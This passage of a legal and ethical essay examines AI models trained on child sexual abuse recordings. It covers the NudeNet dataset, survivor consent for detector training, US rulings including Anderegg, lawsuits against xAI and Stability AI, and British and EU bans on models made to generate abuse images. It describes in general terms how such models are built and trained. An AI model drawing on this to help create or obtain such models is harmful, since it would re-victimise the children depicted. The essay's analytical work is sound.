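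Suppose one person trains a first model on recordings of abuse, uses it to generate a million pictures, trains a second model on those pictures, then deletes everything else and releases only the second model. The survivors still have a complaint, because the maker planned from the start to get from the recordings what the second model now provides. A developer who unknowingly collects some of those pictures from the web is much less to blame. If an output inherits a wrong only when it serves the purpose behind that wrong, a second model made for sexual use inherits it, but one made to draw lakes does not.

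Training a model on another model's output does much more to hide the original use of abuse imagery than to remove that wrong. A newly generated picture is not on any hash list, so an inspector could check every picture used to train the second-generation model and find no recording of abuse. To learn whether a model is clean, the inspector would need a record of how developers trained each model that supplied its data.

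### Detectors and the NudeNet dataset

Some models trained on abuse images are classifiers rather than image generators. Websites use them to find nudity or suspected abuse among the images people upload.

The best-documented example is NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and adult pornography sites, which developers used to train a nudity classifier. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported that nearly 680 of the images were known or suspected to be CSAM or other abusive material showing minors. More than 120 images showed identified or known victims. Unpublished's *Dataset used to train AI models contains child sex abuse images* (2025) described these as images of more than 120 victims, but several images may show the same child.

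About one image in a thousand was therefore suspect, well over a thousand times the suspected rate in LAION-5B. The comparison is rough because the Canadian figure includes harmful material that may not count as CSAM. That figure is also a minimum, since the analysts did not look for uncatalogued abuse images.

The dataset was available on Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, from June 2019 until the centre asked the site to remove the images. The centre found more than 250 academic works that cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. It reviewed 50 of them and found that 13 had used the dataset and 29 had relied on the classifier or model. Those 29 resemble the second-generation case because their researchers could benefit from what the classifier had learned without possessing the images.

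The Canadian Centre for Child Protection made four recommendations. People who distribute or use training datasets should take steps to keep abuse images out, if necessary with help from organisations that can verify the material. Distributors of datasets and models should give users a way to report illegal content. Research ethics boards should ask where a project's data comes from and require reasonable checks. Governments should regulate how people develop and use AI. The recommendation to ethics boards would have made the most difference here, because a board that asked about NudeNet's source would have learned that its makers took the images from pornography sites and social media.

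Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, raised a more basic objection in 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*. He said the victims had almost certainly not agreed to anyone distributing the images or training on them, and that even if the ends were noble, "they don't justify the means in this case".

The last three words matter, because Farid developed PhotoDNA, which also depends on recordings of abuse. Someone has to fingerprint each one, usually without asking the person in it. *Survivor Perspectives on Institutional Use of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ballin, Humphries and colleagues, 2025) quotes a critic who complains that survivors seem "largely absent from consideration" in that system. Presumably Farid does not think every protective use without consent is wrong. But a fingerprint helps the person in the recording,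 because it helps to find further copies, whereas a classifier mostly helps other people, because it can find recordings nobody has listed.

Using recordings of one child's abuse to protect other children can be justified, but only if the recordings are needed and their holders expose them as little as possible. NudeNet met neither condition. Its classifier was meant to recognise nudity, and pictures of consenting adults would have been enough for that. Nobody included the abuse images to help find abuse, and for six years anyone who downloaded the dataset received them.

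A project described in *Detecting sexually explicit content* (2024) has a much better case. Its researchers wanted to detect CSAM itself, and worked with data collected and annotated by experts at NASK-Dyżurnet, a Polish public agency whose staff handle illegal material every day. They accept that a detector can learn some things from adult pornography but believe this is not enough. Ballin and colleagues describe the usual safeguards for such work as "hands off" (the material stays in police custody) and "eyes off" (nobody outside the investigation looks at it).

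Whether the recordings are needed affects a whole field of research. *Artificial intelligence and child sexual abuse* (2025), a review by the Australian Institute of Criminology, found 33 empirical studies published between 2010 and early 2024, all about detecting or investigating abuse. Some newer work avoids recordings. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) presents a way to tell whether someone has specialised an image model for making CSAM, and its developers never possessed or generated any. But their method classifies models rather than pictures, so it doesn't show that a picture classifier can work without recordings. They also warn that the adult images they collected online may include intimate pictures shared without consent.

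Another approach is the My Pictures Matter project, described in the Australian Federal Police's *AFP launches call to action to help combat child sexual abuse*, in which adults donate ordinary photographs from their own childhoods to help train a detector. A detector might combine what it learns about children from these photographs with what it learns about sexual content from pictures of adults, much as an image generator can combine things that appear only separately in its training data. If such a detector worked as well as one trained on recordings of abuse, the justification for using recordings would disappear. The Polish researchers' view suggests that it would not work as well, but testing both kinds of detector on the same material would show whether that is true.

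### When a survivor agrees

Some adult survivors would probably let the police use recordings of their abuse to train a detector. Ballin and colleagues quote a lawyer for abused children who said that several clients "would have welcomed police use of their images" to track down abusers, and that being consulted would have given them a sense of control.

Others feel differently. *'Held at ransom'*, an article about early findings from interviews with survivors, reports that they had several concerns about the use of such recordings even for legitimate purposes. In Monash University's *Handle with care*, which summarises an Australian study, participants say that even lawful use "can feel like a continuation of the original harm". The study drew on interviews with 13 survivors and 11 professionals, along with 87 anonymous survey responses. A sample this small can show what views survivors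 hold but not how common each one is. Ballin and colleagues searched the literature and found no substantial earlier research on what survivors think of the full range of ways organisations use these recordings.

If a survivor does agree to a use of the recordings, she no longer has a complaint about that use. On Ripstein's view, authority over the recordings includes the power to permit their use as well as to forbid it. But agreeing to one protective use does not mean agreeing to all of them. Ballin and colleagues describe an Australian police unit that showed seized images to offenders to maintain its officers' undercover identities. A survivor who would gladly help train a detector might be horrified by that.

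She also cannot agree on behalf of another child in the same recording. Benn argues that a proxy may consent to medical care for someone who is unconscious, but never to the making of sexual images of that person. A detector makes no sexual images, so this rule might let a court or guardian approve protective use for a young child. That approval would be a judgement about what is good for the child, not the child's own consent.

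A survivor also cannot consent retroactively. If she discovers that her pictures were in NudeNet and says she doesn't mind, she is forgiving people who never asked her. Nor can researchers infer consent from the fact that a picture is public. To test their safeguards, Creţu and colleagues used ordinary photographs from a celebrity child's social media profiles, believing at the time that posting them showed the child agreed to their being public. They now say that researchers should ideally ask both the child and a parent.

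Her permission would also justify much less if the recordings were not used for protective work. Suppose she let someone train an image generator on them and use it to make sexual images of her as a child. She might have given up her own complaint, though it is doubtful that an adult can do so on behalf of the child she was. The pictures could still encourage abuse, and Levy's and Patridge's objections, which don't depend on her consent, would apply to them just as they do to a clean model's pictures.

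For consent to mean much, survivors need to know what happens if they change their minds. Donors to My Pictures Matter can withdraw their photographs from the dataset, but removing a picture from any dataset does not change a detector already trained on it. Consent forms should explain this.

Asking survivors for consent can also do harm. Ballin and colleagues cite an analysis by Suzanne Ost and Alisdair Gillespie, who concluded on theoretical grounds that telling adults about recordings they did not know existed would probably do more harm than good. The Monash study proposes letting survivors opt in to being notified, which would avoid approaching people who would rather not know. But survivors who have died or have not been identified cannot opt in, so a detector trained only with consent could not use their recordings.

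If a survivor refuses, the police can usually respect her wishes, because leaving out one person's recordings probably makes very little difference to a detector trained on thousands. They would have a stronger reason to override her if so many survivors refused that the detector no longer worked, or if they needed the recording to find a child in danger.

| Case | Is a real person depicted? | Was a record of abuse used? | Is anyone newly wronged? |
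|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly generated image from a clean model | No | No | No identifiable person, though it may contribute to harm to women or to future abuse |
| Sexual image from a copy of an abuse-trained model | Only if a real child's likeness survives | Yes, indirectly | Anyone recognisable, and arguably the survivors as a group if the copy's ability came from their recordings |
| NudeNet classifier | No, it produces labels | Yes | Yes, the people in the abuse images |
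| Detector trained in police custody without consent | No | Yes | Arguably not, if the recordings are needed and well protected |
| Detector trained with a survivor's consent | No | Yes | Not the survivor, but perhaps others in the recordings who did not agree |

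## How United States courts treat abuse images in training data

American law can ban a sexual picture of a child either because someone used a real child to make it or because it is obscene, which does not depend on how it was made. If neither ground applies, the First Amendment generally protects the picture. No appeals court appears to have decided whether a developer who trains a model on recordings of abuse has "used" those children to make the pictures the model later generates.

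### Obscenity, and what people keep at home

The Supreme Court ruled in 1957 that the First Amendment does not protect obscene material, because "the social interest in order and morality" outweighs any benefit of the material. Since *Miller v. California* (1973), a work counts as obscene only if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals, as a whole, to a "prurient" (roughly, unhealthy) interest in sex. It must also show sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

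Obscenity law does not depend on what happened to the people shown, so a jury can convict someone over a drawing of a person who never existed. This conflicts with premise 1 of the argument that generated images have no victim, which was that the law may ban conduct only if it harms or wrongs someone. The 1957 ruling is close to plain legal moralism.

*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) created one exception. Police had found three reels of obscene film in a man's house, and Georgia convicted him of possessing them, arguing that it was protecting his mind from the films. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, holding that the state cannot dictate what a person reads or watches alone at home. Under later rulings, the right to keep an obscene film at home does not include a right to buy it, import it or carry it across state lines, as the Seventh Circuit recounts in its 2026 opinion in *United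 States v. Anderegg*, reprinted by Law.co.

### Recordings of real children

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court made sexual recordings of real children a category of unprotected speech separate from obscenity. New York had convicted a man of selling two films to an undercover officer under a law that applied whether or not the material was obscene. The Court upheld the law mainly because such films harm the children in them. A recording preserves the abuse permanently, and its circulation makes the harm worse. Selling recordings also gives people a financial reason to make more. The justices thought such material had very little value to weigh against these harms.

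None of these things is part of the obscenity test. *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) gives the example of a journalist's photograph of a soldier abusing a child in a war zone. The photograph has serious value, so it is not obscene, but it still records a child's abuse.

*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended this reasoning to possession at home. Ohio had convicted a man for possessing four photographs, and he argued that *Stanley* protected him. The Court disagreed because Ohio was trying to protect the children photographed and shrink the market for such pictures, whereas Georgia had been trying to protect viewers' minds from obscenity. Whether a person may keep an obscene picture at home therefore depends on whether someone used a real child to make it.

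### "Creates no victims by its production"

In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to computer images that "appear to be" of a minor. The law covered images even if they were not obscene, so when a trade association for the adult film industry challenged it, the government had to defend it under *Ferber*. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that *Ferber* did not apply because a virtual image "records no crime and creates no victims by its production".

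The government also argued that offenders might use virtual images to groom children, or that the images might encourage them to commit abuse. Kennedy answered that the government can't ban speech for adults merely because a child might see it, and that the link between the images and later abuse was too remote. He thought it implausible that virtual images would sustain the market for real recordings. The government also said that it would struggle to prosecute people for real recordings if it had to prove the recordings were real. Kennedy replied that it may not suppress lawful speech as a way to suppress unlawful speech. But he left open the possibility that somebody might one day show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse.

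Kennedy's phrase about victims describes how people make a picture, so it concerns premise 3, that nobody used a child in making it. The ruling protects images made without real children. If training a model on a recording counts as using the child in it, the Court's reasoning suggests that the ruling does not protect sexual images of children that the model generates.

Congress responded in 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which changed the definition the Court had struck down to cover computer images "indistinguishable from" those of a real minor. Pfefferkorn doubts that this differs much from the earlier wording, "appears to be". By early 2024, no court had ruled on whether the new wording was constitutional.

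The Act also created an offence for obscene pictures of minors, which covers drawings and computer images and does not require that the minor exist. Prosecutors long neglected it. In December 2023 Pfefferkorn found 7,475 federal decisions that cited the main CSAM statute and 138 that cited the statute for this offence. She predicted that realistic generated images would lead prosecutors to use it more, because they would not have to prove that a child is real. But they do have to prove obscenity, and they sometimes fail. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed a conviction over a simple drawing of an adolescent because it did not find the drawing patently offensive.

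### Morphed images

Kennedy did not decide whether the First Amendment protects morphed images, but he remarked that they "implicate the interests of real children" and are to that extent closer to the films in *Ferber*.

The appeals courts that have considered morphed images mostly hold that the First Amendment does not protect them at all. The Second Circuit reached this view in 2011, the Sixth in 2012 and the Fifth in 2020. They reasoned that a morphed image damages the child's reputation, feelings and privacy, even though nobody abused the child to make it.

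The Eighth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Anderson* (2014). It held that the First Amendment protects a morphed image if neither of the source pictures records abuse. But the government may restrict even protected speech if it has a strong enough reason, and the court upheld the charge because distributing the picture would psychologically harm the child. Both approaches led to a conviction, but the Eighth Circuit's requires the government to justify the restriction. That would be harder if the maker had never shown the picture to anyone and the child did not know about it.

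The legal scholar Benjamin Sobel argues that when defendants challenge bans on outrageous depictions, including morphed images, courts treat fictional pictures as if they were records of fact, and so avoid asking how far a state may ban a picture for being outrageous. In *A Real Account of Deep Fakes*, Sobel (2026) writes that photographs and videos record events, whereas deepfakes "merely depict them", and that a good reason for regulating records may not be a good reason for regulating depictions. Sobel still thinks the law is right to ban pornographic deepfakes, because they cause harm whether or not anyone believes them.

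Under this distinction, a wholly generated image is a depiction, even if the developer trained the model on recordings of abuse. It doesn't show what happened to any particular child, so distributing it does not circulate a record of anyone's abuse. A memorised copy of a training image does record the abuse, as a photocopy would, so *Ferber* should apply to it directly. For any other output of a model trained on abuse images, a prosecutor who relies on *Ferber* has to argue from how the image was made.

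### Whether training uses a child

The federal definition of CSAM includes a picture whose production "involves the use of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct". Congress wrote these words with cameras in mind, but Pfefferkorn argues that they also cover an image generated by a model trained on recordings of abuse, whether or not the image looks real.

She also thinks there is a "strong argument" that a ban on such images would be constitutional, for two reasons adapted from *Ferber*. First, generating the images relies on training sets that contain recordings of abuse, and the continued circulation of those recordings harms the children again. Second, if people trade recordings to train models, that trade may give abusers a reason to make more. She writes that, for either reason, the images have what Kennedy called "a proximate link to the crime from which it came".

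Her paper arranges the law as a sequence of questions about a generated image.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is it obscene? | The obscenity statute can ban it | Ask the next question |
| Does it show an identifiable child? | The CSAM statute can ban it | Ask the next question |
| Did the developer train the model on any recordings of abuse? | The CSAM statute can probably ban it | The CSAM statute cannot ban it |

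Training data matters only when a picture isn't obscene and doesn't show an identifiable person, because those grounds for a ban come first. Pfefferkorn expects most AI-generated CSAM to be obscene, so few prosecutions for making or sharing it would depend on the training data. Possession at home is different, because *Stanley* protects possessing obscene pictures there, while *Osborne* lets states ban possessing recordings of real children. If images from a model trained on abuse imagery are treated like those recordings, a state can ban them even in the home, and Pfefferkorn says it surely can. The training data could then determine whether private possession is a crime.

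The argument is weakest on causation. Kennedy's "proximate link" described recordings, which could not exist without the abuse. A base model would probably have produced much the same picture without training on abuse images, though the model of Olivia could not have produced her face without pictures of her. The point about circulation also has a gap. A developer who downloads recordings adds to the number of copies, but a user who later generates a picture doesn't need anyone to copy the recordings again.

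A prosecutor could answer that the statute requires only that production "involves" the use of a child, whether or not that use made a difference. But this reading covers too much, because the definition applies to pictures of sexually explicit conduct in general, including conduct between adults. If every output of an early Stable Diffusion model involved the use of abused children, then adult pornography made with that model would legally be child pornography.

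Pfefferkorn asks how far *Ferber* can extend to pictures of adults, or to pictures that aren't sexual, when abuse images are "somewhere in their metaphorical DNA". She calls this a new conundrum and does not resolve it. A court could avoid extending *Ferber* absurdly far by requiring that the abuse images contributed substantially to the picture. The prosecution would then have to measure their influence, which nobody can currently do for a base model.

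Her third question is whether the developer trained on *any* recordings, so a single one would be enough. The prosecution would not have to measure influence, but the overreach would be worse.

The defendant's knowledge is another obstacle, because the CSAM statute punishes only people who act knowingly. Someone who fine-tunes a model on recordings of abuse knows what went into it, while someone who downloads a finished picture usually can't tell which model made it. Pfefferkorn does not think that everyone who downloaded LAION-5B committed a crime. When she wrote, the law did not cover abuse-trained models. She proposes that Congress ban them but exempt people who neither knew nor had reason to know about the training. If courts read a similar limit into the law on images, that law would mostly apply to people who make victim models or seek them out. In those cases it is also most plausible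 that the wrong done in training extends to the picture.

Limiting guilt to users who know what was in the training data could have odd results for a well-known base model. If two people generate similar pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and only one has read about Thiel's study, only that person would be guilty.

Finally, the prosecution would have to prove what the developer trained the model on. Since 2002, courts have repeatedly held that in an ordinary CSAM case the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the child is real. This has seldom been hard, because jurors may decide by looking at the pictures, and a defendant who merely says that a computer could have made them usually loses. But jurors can't tell what a model was trained on by looking at a picture it generated, unless the picture shows a known victim. The prosecution would have to establish which version of which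 model the defendant used, whether anyone had fine-tuned it, and which images each developer had downloaded.

Thiel's study shows that the makers of the first Stable Diffusion models very likely trained them on some abuse images, but a jury might still have a reasonable doubt. Pfefferkorn cites a judge who warned in a 2008 case that prosecutors can't rely on "the law of averages" by arguing that pictures must show real children because most abuse images do. It would be similarly weak to argue that a developer must have trained on abuse images because most large collections of web pictures contain some.

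Pfefferkorn expects prosecutors to have more success against people who train models than against people who only possess generated images. Prosecutors can often avoid bringing charges over generated images, because people who keep them may also keep recordings of real abuse. In one Alabama case, a man had more than 100,000 computer-generated images, but the government charged him with a single count of possessing photographic CSAM.

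### *United States v. Anderegg*

The first federal appeals court to rule on the private possession of AI-generated CSAM decided nothing about training data. According to the government's account in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026), Anderegg installed Stable Diffusion on his laptop, used it to generate hundreds of sexual images of children, and sent some to a minor on Instagram. Meta, which owns Instagram, reported the account to NCMEC in October 2023. No jury has yet heard these allegations.

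Prosecutors brought three charges under the 2003 obscenity statute, for producing, distributing and possessing the images, and a fourth for sending obscene material to a child under sixteen. In February 2025 the trial judge, James Peterson, dismissed the possession charge because *Stanley* protects the private possession of obscene material at home, but he let the other three stand. Pfefferkorn (2025) explains in *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* that Peterson refused to extend *Stanley* to producing obscene images at home, because the case was about possession and the Supreme Court had not extended it in the 55 years since.

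The government appealed over the possession charge. At the hearing, it conceded that the images show no actual child and cannot "be linked to an actual child". It also said this charge rested only on Anderegg having the images in his home.

On 25 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal. The government had argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg had downloaded Stable Diffusion and his computer had crossed state lines. Judge John Lee, writing for the court, replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* applies only to pictures of adults, but Lee held that *Stanley* depended on where the material was, not on what it showed.

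Lee considered whether the government had a reason strong enough to override *Stanley*, as Ohio had in *Osborne*. The government argued that offenders use such pictures to groom children, that the pictures make abuse seem normal, that banning them would shrink the market for real recordings, and that investigators can no longer easily tell them from real recordings. The Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002 but left room for better evidence of a link to abuse. Lee found that the government was repeating its old arguments. The judges looked at some of the research and called the results inconclusive. They had "some misgivings" about applying a precedent from before modern image generators, but a lower court cannot overrule the Supreme Court.

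The ruling is narrow. It makes the ban on possession unconstitutional as applied to obscene images that depict no real child and are kept at home. The statute stays in place, and the ruling does not affect the other three charges against Anderegg. It binds only the federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

### The question the government did not raise

In a separate opinion joined by Joshua Kolar, one of the other two judges on the panel, Lee asked the Supreme Court for guidance in a suitable case. Two justices had said in 2002 that technology might one day make real recordings too hard to prosecute, and Lee thought that day might have come.

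Citing Sobel's article on the CSAM found in training data, he then suggested, though the government had not argued it, that the market for generated images might increase demand for real ones. If so, the concerns behind *Osborne* would apply. But he said the record in this case was insufficient to evaluate such issues.

The appeal came before any trial, so the only facts the court had were the allegations. The summary of them doesn't specify which version of Stable Diffusion Anderegg used. The government alleges that he added components to it, and their training data is also unknown. Another problem was the government's concession that the pictures can't "be linked" to any abused children. It presumably meant that nobody could identify a child in them, but it will have to avoid repeating that concession if it wants to argue in a later case that training creates such a link.

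Pfefferkorn's main argument depends on whether making an image used the children in the training data, so it covers only images from models trained on abuse imagery and requires evidence about what one developer did. Lee's suggestion instead concerns demand for new recordings of abuse. If generated images as a whole increase that demand, the government could perhaps justify banning all of them, including those from models trained without abuse imagery, because a ban that depended on the model would be hard to enforce. Lee's argument, however, requires evidence about what abusers do.

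The scholar Clay Calvert also wants the Supreme Court to intervene. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (2026), written in November, he argues that *Anderegg* shows the need to clarify both obscenity law and the law on virtual images. The government had until 23 November to ask the Court to hear the case, unless a justice extended the deadline. As of early December, there were no news reports of such a request or of the Seventh Circuit agreeing to rehear the case.

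If the Court takes it up, it could narrow *Stanley* so that the right to keep obscene material at home no longer covers pictures of children. That would let states ban private possession without deciding whether the pictures have a victim.

### Suits against xAI and Stability AI

Two civil suits in California may produce the evidence about training that *Anderegg* lacked. The plaintiffs' claims about the companies are so far unproven.

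Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI on 16 March 2026, according to *AI-generated Child Pornography Deepfake Litigation* (2026), a page by Lieff Cabraser, one of their law firms. They say that people used Grok to turn ordinary photographs of them into AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In July their lawyers added two plaintiffs, from Wyoming and Wisconsin, and a second defendant, Stability AI, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

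Lieff Cabraser alleges that Stability AI trained early versions of its models on a dataset "known to contain CSAM", then released them without adequate safeguards, and that other developers used them to build apps for making fake nudes. It also says that Stability AI added stronger restrictions in a later version, then removed them from the next one because the restricted version was less popular.

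Thiel's study supports part of this, but it appeared after the early models were released, so it doesn't show what the company knew when it trained them. Stability AI responded to the study by saying it had used a filtered subset of the data.

These plaintiffs do not need to prove that either company trained on abuse images, because the generated pictures show them and they are victims either way. The two proposed national classes cover people whose childhood pictures someone turned into sexual images using Grok or an app built on Stability AI's models. A survivor whose recordings were in LAION-5B would not belong to either class unless someone had also depicted them in this way.

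The second suit centres on training. The plaintiff, known as Jane Doe 1, is a survivor whose abuse began before she reached school age. She sued xAI in the federal court in San Jose on 26 August 2026, the day after the *Anderegg* ruling. Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026) and The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026) both give that date. She alleges that xAI trained Grok on recordings of her abuse, that Grok has generated new images of her, and that xAI then used Grok's pictures as further training material. She wants to represent a class that could number in the thousands.

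Her suit says, according to The Star, that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection identified AI-generated material depicting her. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* reports that hash values from the recordings have allegedly appeared in deepfakes made with Grok. Her lawyers also note that Grok's terms of service treat posts on X, the social network linked to xAI, as training material, and they infer that Grok probably learned from any CSAM posted there.

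The hash values could be strong evidence, but they have more than one explanation. A match with a perceptual hash means that a picture closely resembles a known recording. Grok might have memorised the recording in training, or a user might have uploaded it and asked Grok to alter it. The altered picture could match the same hash even if xAI had never trained on any CSAM. The inference from the terms of service is weaker, because a company may collect a picture and filter it out before training, as Amazon says it did. xAI's records could settle both points, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over such records.

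Both suits rely on Masha's Law, which lets people sue if they were victims of certain federal sex crimes as children, including CSAM offences. A successful plaintiff can claim either her actual losses or a fixed $150,000. In *Doe v. Boland*, a suit over morphed images brought under the same law, the Sixth Circuit upheld the fixed sum for each of two children.

The fixed sum would help a survivor who objects to training, because she would not have to put a dollar figure on the harm it caused her, which the courts struggled to do in *Paroline*. But she would still have to show that the company committed one of the listed crimes and that she suffered a personal injury as a result. The list includes knowingly possessing recordings of her abuse but not training a model. So a company that collected the recordings by accident could say it didn't know it had them, and a survivor who learned of the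 training only from her lawyer might find it hard to prove an injury.

Jane Doe 1 has a stronger case if Grok has produced new images of her, because she can point to those images. But she could then win without the court deciding whether training alone would have made xAI liable. The best plaintiff for settling that question would be a class member whose recordings xAI used but whom Grok has never depicted.

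The suit seeks damages and court orders to prevent further harm. Daily Journal reports that one order would require xAI to destroy all the CSAM it allegedly generated. Deleting those images would not change what Grok had learned from the recordings.

xAI did not reply to CyberScoop's request for comment, and The Star reported that its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately respond either. In January, months before Jane Doe 1 sued, Elon Musk had written that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok, but that was a statement about Grok's output and not about its training. By early December 2026, there were no reports that a judge had ruled on whether either suit could proceed.

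## Bans that do not require a victim

British prosecutors can convict someone of making an AI-generated image of child sexual abuse without proving that it depicts a real child or investigating the model's training. Several other laws work the same way, as do AI companies' rules for their own models. These laws and rules ban an image for what it shows, so they would apply even if premise 3 were true and nobody had used a child in making the picture.

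### British law on images

The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime to take, make, show or distribute an indecent photograph of a child. Since 1994 it has also covered "pseudo-photographs", images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. The law treats a pseudo-photograph as showing a child if it gives the impression that the person in it is a child, even if that person does not exist. The maximum prison sentence is ten years for making an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child and five for possessing one.

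A 2009 act created the possession offence Suzanne Ost examined, which applies to pictures that nobody would mistake for a photograph. It covers drawings and cartoons of imaginary children, but only if they are pornographic and also grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Neither law makes an exception for pictures kept at home, so someone in England who did what Steven Anderegg allegedly did in Wisconsin could go to prison for possession alone.

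In May 2026 the British government gave four reasons in a factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*: the images often feature real children, offenders use them to groom and blackmail children, they make abuse seem normal, and the growing volume of material could make real victims harder to identify. None of these reasons depends on what was in the training data. The first doesn't apply to wholly generated images, which the word "often" implies exist. The second applies only to people who use the images against a child. The other two could apply to any realistic picture, though the evidence that generated images make abuse seem normal is poor.

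The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates an offence of possessing realistic, explicit pornography in which a reasonable person would think that the people are real and that one of them is, or is pretending to be, under 16. A video made by two consenting adults could therefore be illegal to possess, even though no child took part. A supporter of the ban could still argue that such videos encourage abuse. The act exempts merely fanciful pretences and gives the performers a limited defence. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026.

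### Models made to produce abuse images

Parliament also decided to ban some of the models. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will make it an offence to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer such a thing. "Thing" includes programs, electronic information and services, so it should cover the small files that store the results of fine-tuning. The maximum sentence is five years.

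According to the factsheet, offenders train models on "vast quantities of abuse imagery, or the likeness of a specific child", and sell them for significant profits. But the offence depends on the model's purpose, not its training data. A model fine-tuned to generate abuse imagery is illegal even if neither it nor the model it was built on was trained on any. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was very likely trained on some photographs of abuse, but it presumably remains legal because its makers did not make it to generate such images.

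The government says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", but the statute contains no general exemption for them. A company that adapted a model to produce child abuse images would commit the offence, as would any director who agreed to it. The requirement of purpose protects ordinary developers, but it is unclear how it applies to a model that someone adapted to produce pornography in general and that users mostly choose because it also produces images of children.

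People who possess or supply a banned model have a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect it. So do people who received one without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Websites that store files for users are not liable if they didn't know about the model and remove it promptly once they learn of it. These defences avoid some of the difficulties with Riana Pfefferkorn's proposal for a ban on abuse-trained models in the United States. A prosecutor would not have to reconstruct a training set, because offering a model under a victim's name is good evidence of its purpose.

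In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the offence covers models made to produce illegal drawings as well as realistic images, while in Scotland it covers only models made to produce photographs and pseudo-photographs.

The act became law in April 2026, but its commencement section leaves the start date of this offence to ministers in London and Edinburgh and to Northern Ireland's Department of Justice. In August the government's legislation website still listed the offence as not in force, so it was legal to possess a model like the one of Olivia two years after the Internet Watch Foundation had complained about it.

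The act will also extend the ban on "paedophile manuals", written guides to abusing children, to cover guides to creating the images. Until that change takes effect, someone may lawfully possess instructions for making pseudo-photographs that are illegal to make.

### Permission to test

These laws complicate safety testing, because checking whether a model can produce an illegal image may involve producing one. In November 2025 the British government announced a partial solution that would let ministers designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as authorised testers (press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*). Lord Hanson, the minister who presented the amendments in the House of Lords, called them "vital" for protecting the public (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

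The resulting sections let ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences, including making and possessing indecent images of children and possessing a banned model. Ministers can impose conditions, charge fees and withdraw permission, and they can make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. This power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but testers get the defence only once ministers make the regulations.

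The Internet Watch Foundation welcomed the plan and said that safety needs to be "baked into new technology by design". The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted more. One gap is that these sections allow testing but do not require it, so a developer that does not want to know what its model can do does not have to apply.

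Authorised testers could settle whether results for a harmless stand-in, such as a child wearing glasses, also hold for abuse images, a question Creţu and colleagues had to leave open.

The permission is hard to reconcile with the inheritance claim, that an output carries the wrong done in making the images its model was trained on. If every sexual image from a model trained on abuse imagery wronged the survivors again, a tester who generated a thousand of them would wrong the survivors a thousand times to protect other children. This might still be justified, as it may be when police train a detector on recordings in their custody, but only if the test is necessary and nobody keeps the pictures. If the images are instead bad because of what people do with them, a tester who destroys them immediately does little or no harm.

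### The European Union's revised directive

A 2011 EU directive requires member states to ban realistic sexual images of children who do not exist. Member states may exempt a person who makes such an image, keeps it solely for private use and creates no risk of its spreading, but not if the person used sexual material showing a real child to make it.

This wording comes close to making premise 3 part of the law, although the legislators who wrote it were not thinking of training data. In a country that adopted the exemption, a man who generated an image at home might not be covered if his model was trained on recordings of abuse. He could argue that the directive refers to material used "for the purpose of" producing the image, and that a developer who collected billions of pictures in 2022 had no such purpose. That argument would be much weaker if he had fine-tuned the model on the recordings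 himself.

The EU is now replacing this directive. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed on a revised version on 22 June 2026. Both institutions still had to approve it formally (Mazzantini, 2026, *Child pornography*), and member states will then have to write it into their own law. ECPAT, which campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children, says in *A Win for Children, With More Work Ahead* that the new definition clearly covers AI-generated material, "including when produced for personal use". That seems to end the exemption for such images and any need to know how someone made them.

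The revised directive would also ban designing, adapting or distributing AI systems intended to generate CSAM, according to Digital Watch's *EU agrees tougher child protection rules against AI-generated abuse*. Like the British offence, the ban depends on the system's purpose. Digital Watch's summary does not mention possession of such a system, which the British law covers.

The official reasons are mostly about timing. CE Report's *EU agrees on tougher laws to combat online child sexual abuse* says the Council considered the change necessary because deepfakes and AI-generated abuse material were becoming more common. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on criminal law rules* (2026) also mentions their "proliferation". Lenaers, who led the Parliament's work on the directive, argues in *A turning point for protecting Europe's children online* (2026) that the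 law had "struggled to keep pace with the digital world". These are good reasons to act now if the images are wrong, but they do not explain who is wronged when an image shows no real person and its maker never shares it.

### American states

Some American state laws refer to how the images are made. A 2023 Texas law covers computer-generated sexual images made using a real child's image, but only if the child is recognisable. This condition excludes a survivor who appears in a model's training data but not in the images it generates. In 2025 Texas added an offence covering obscene images that appear to show a child, whether the child is real, a cartoon or AI-generated. Anyone prosecuted under it for private possession could raise the argument that succeeded in *Anderegg*, though that ruling does not bind Texas courts.

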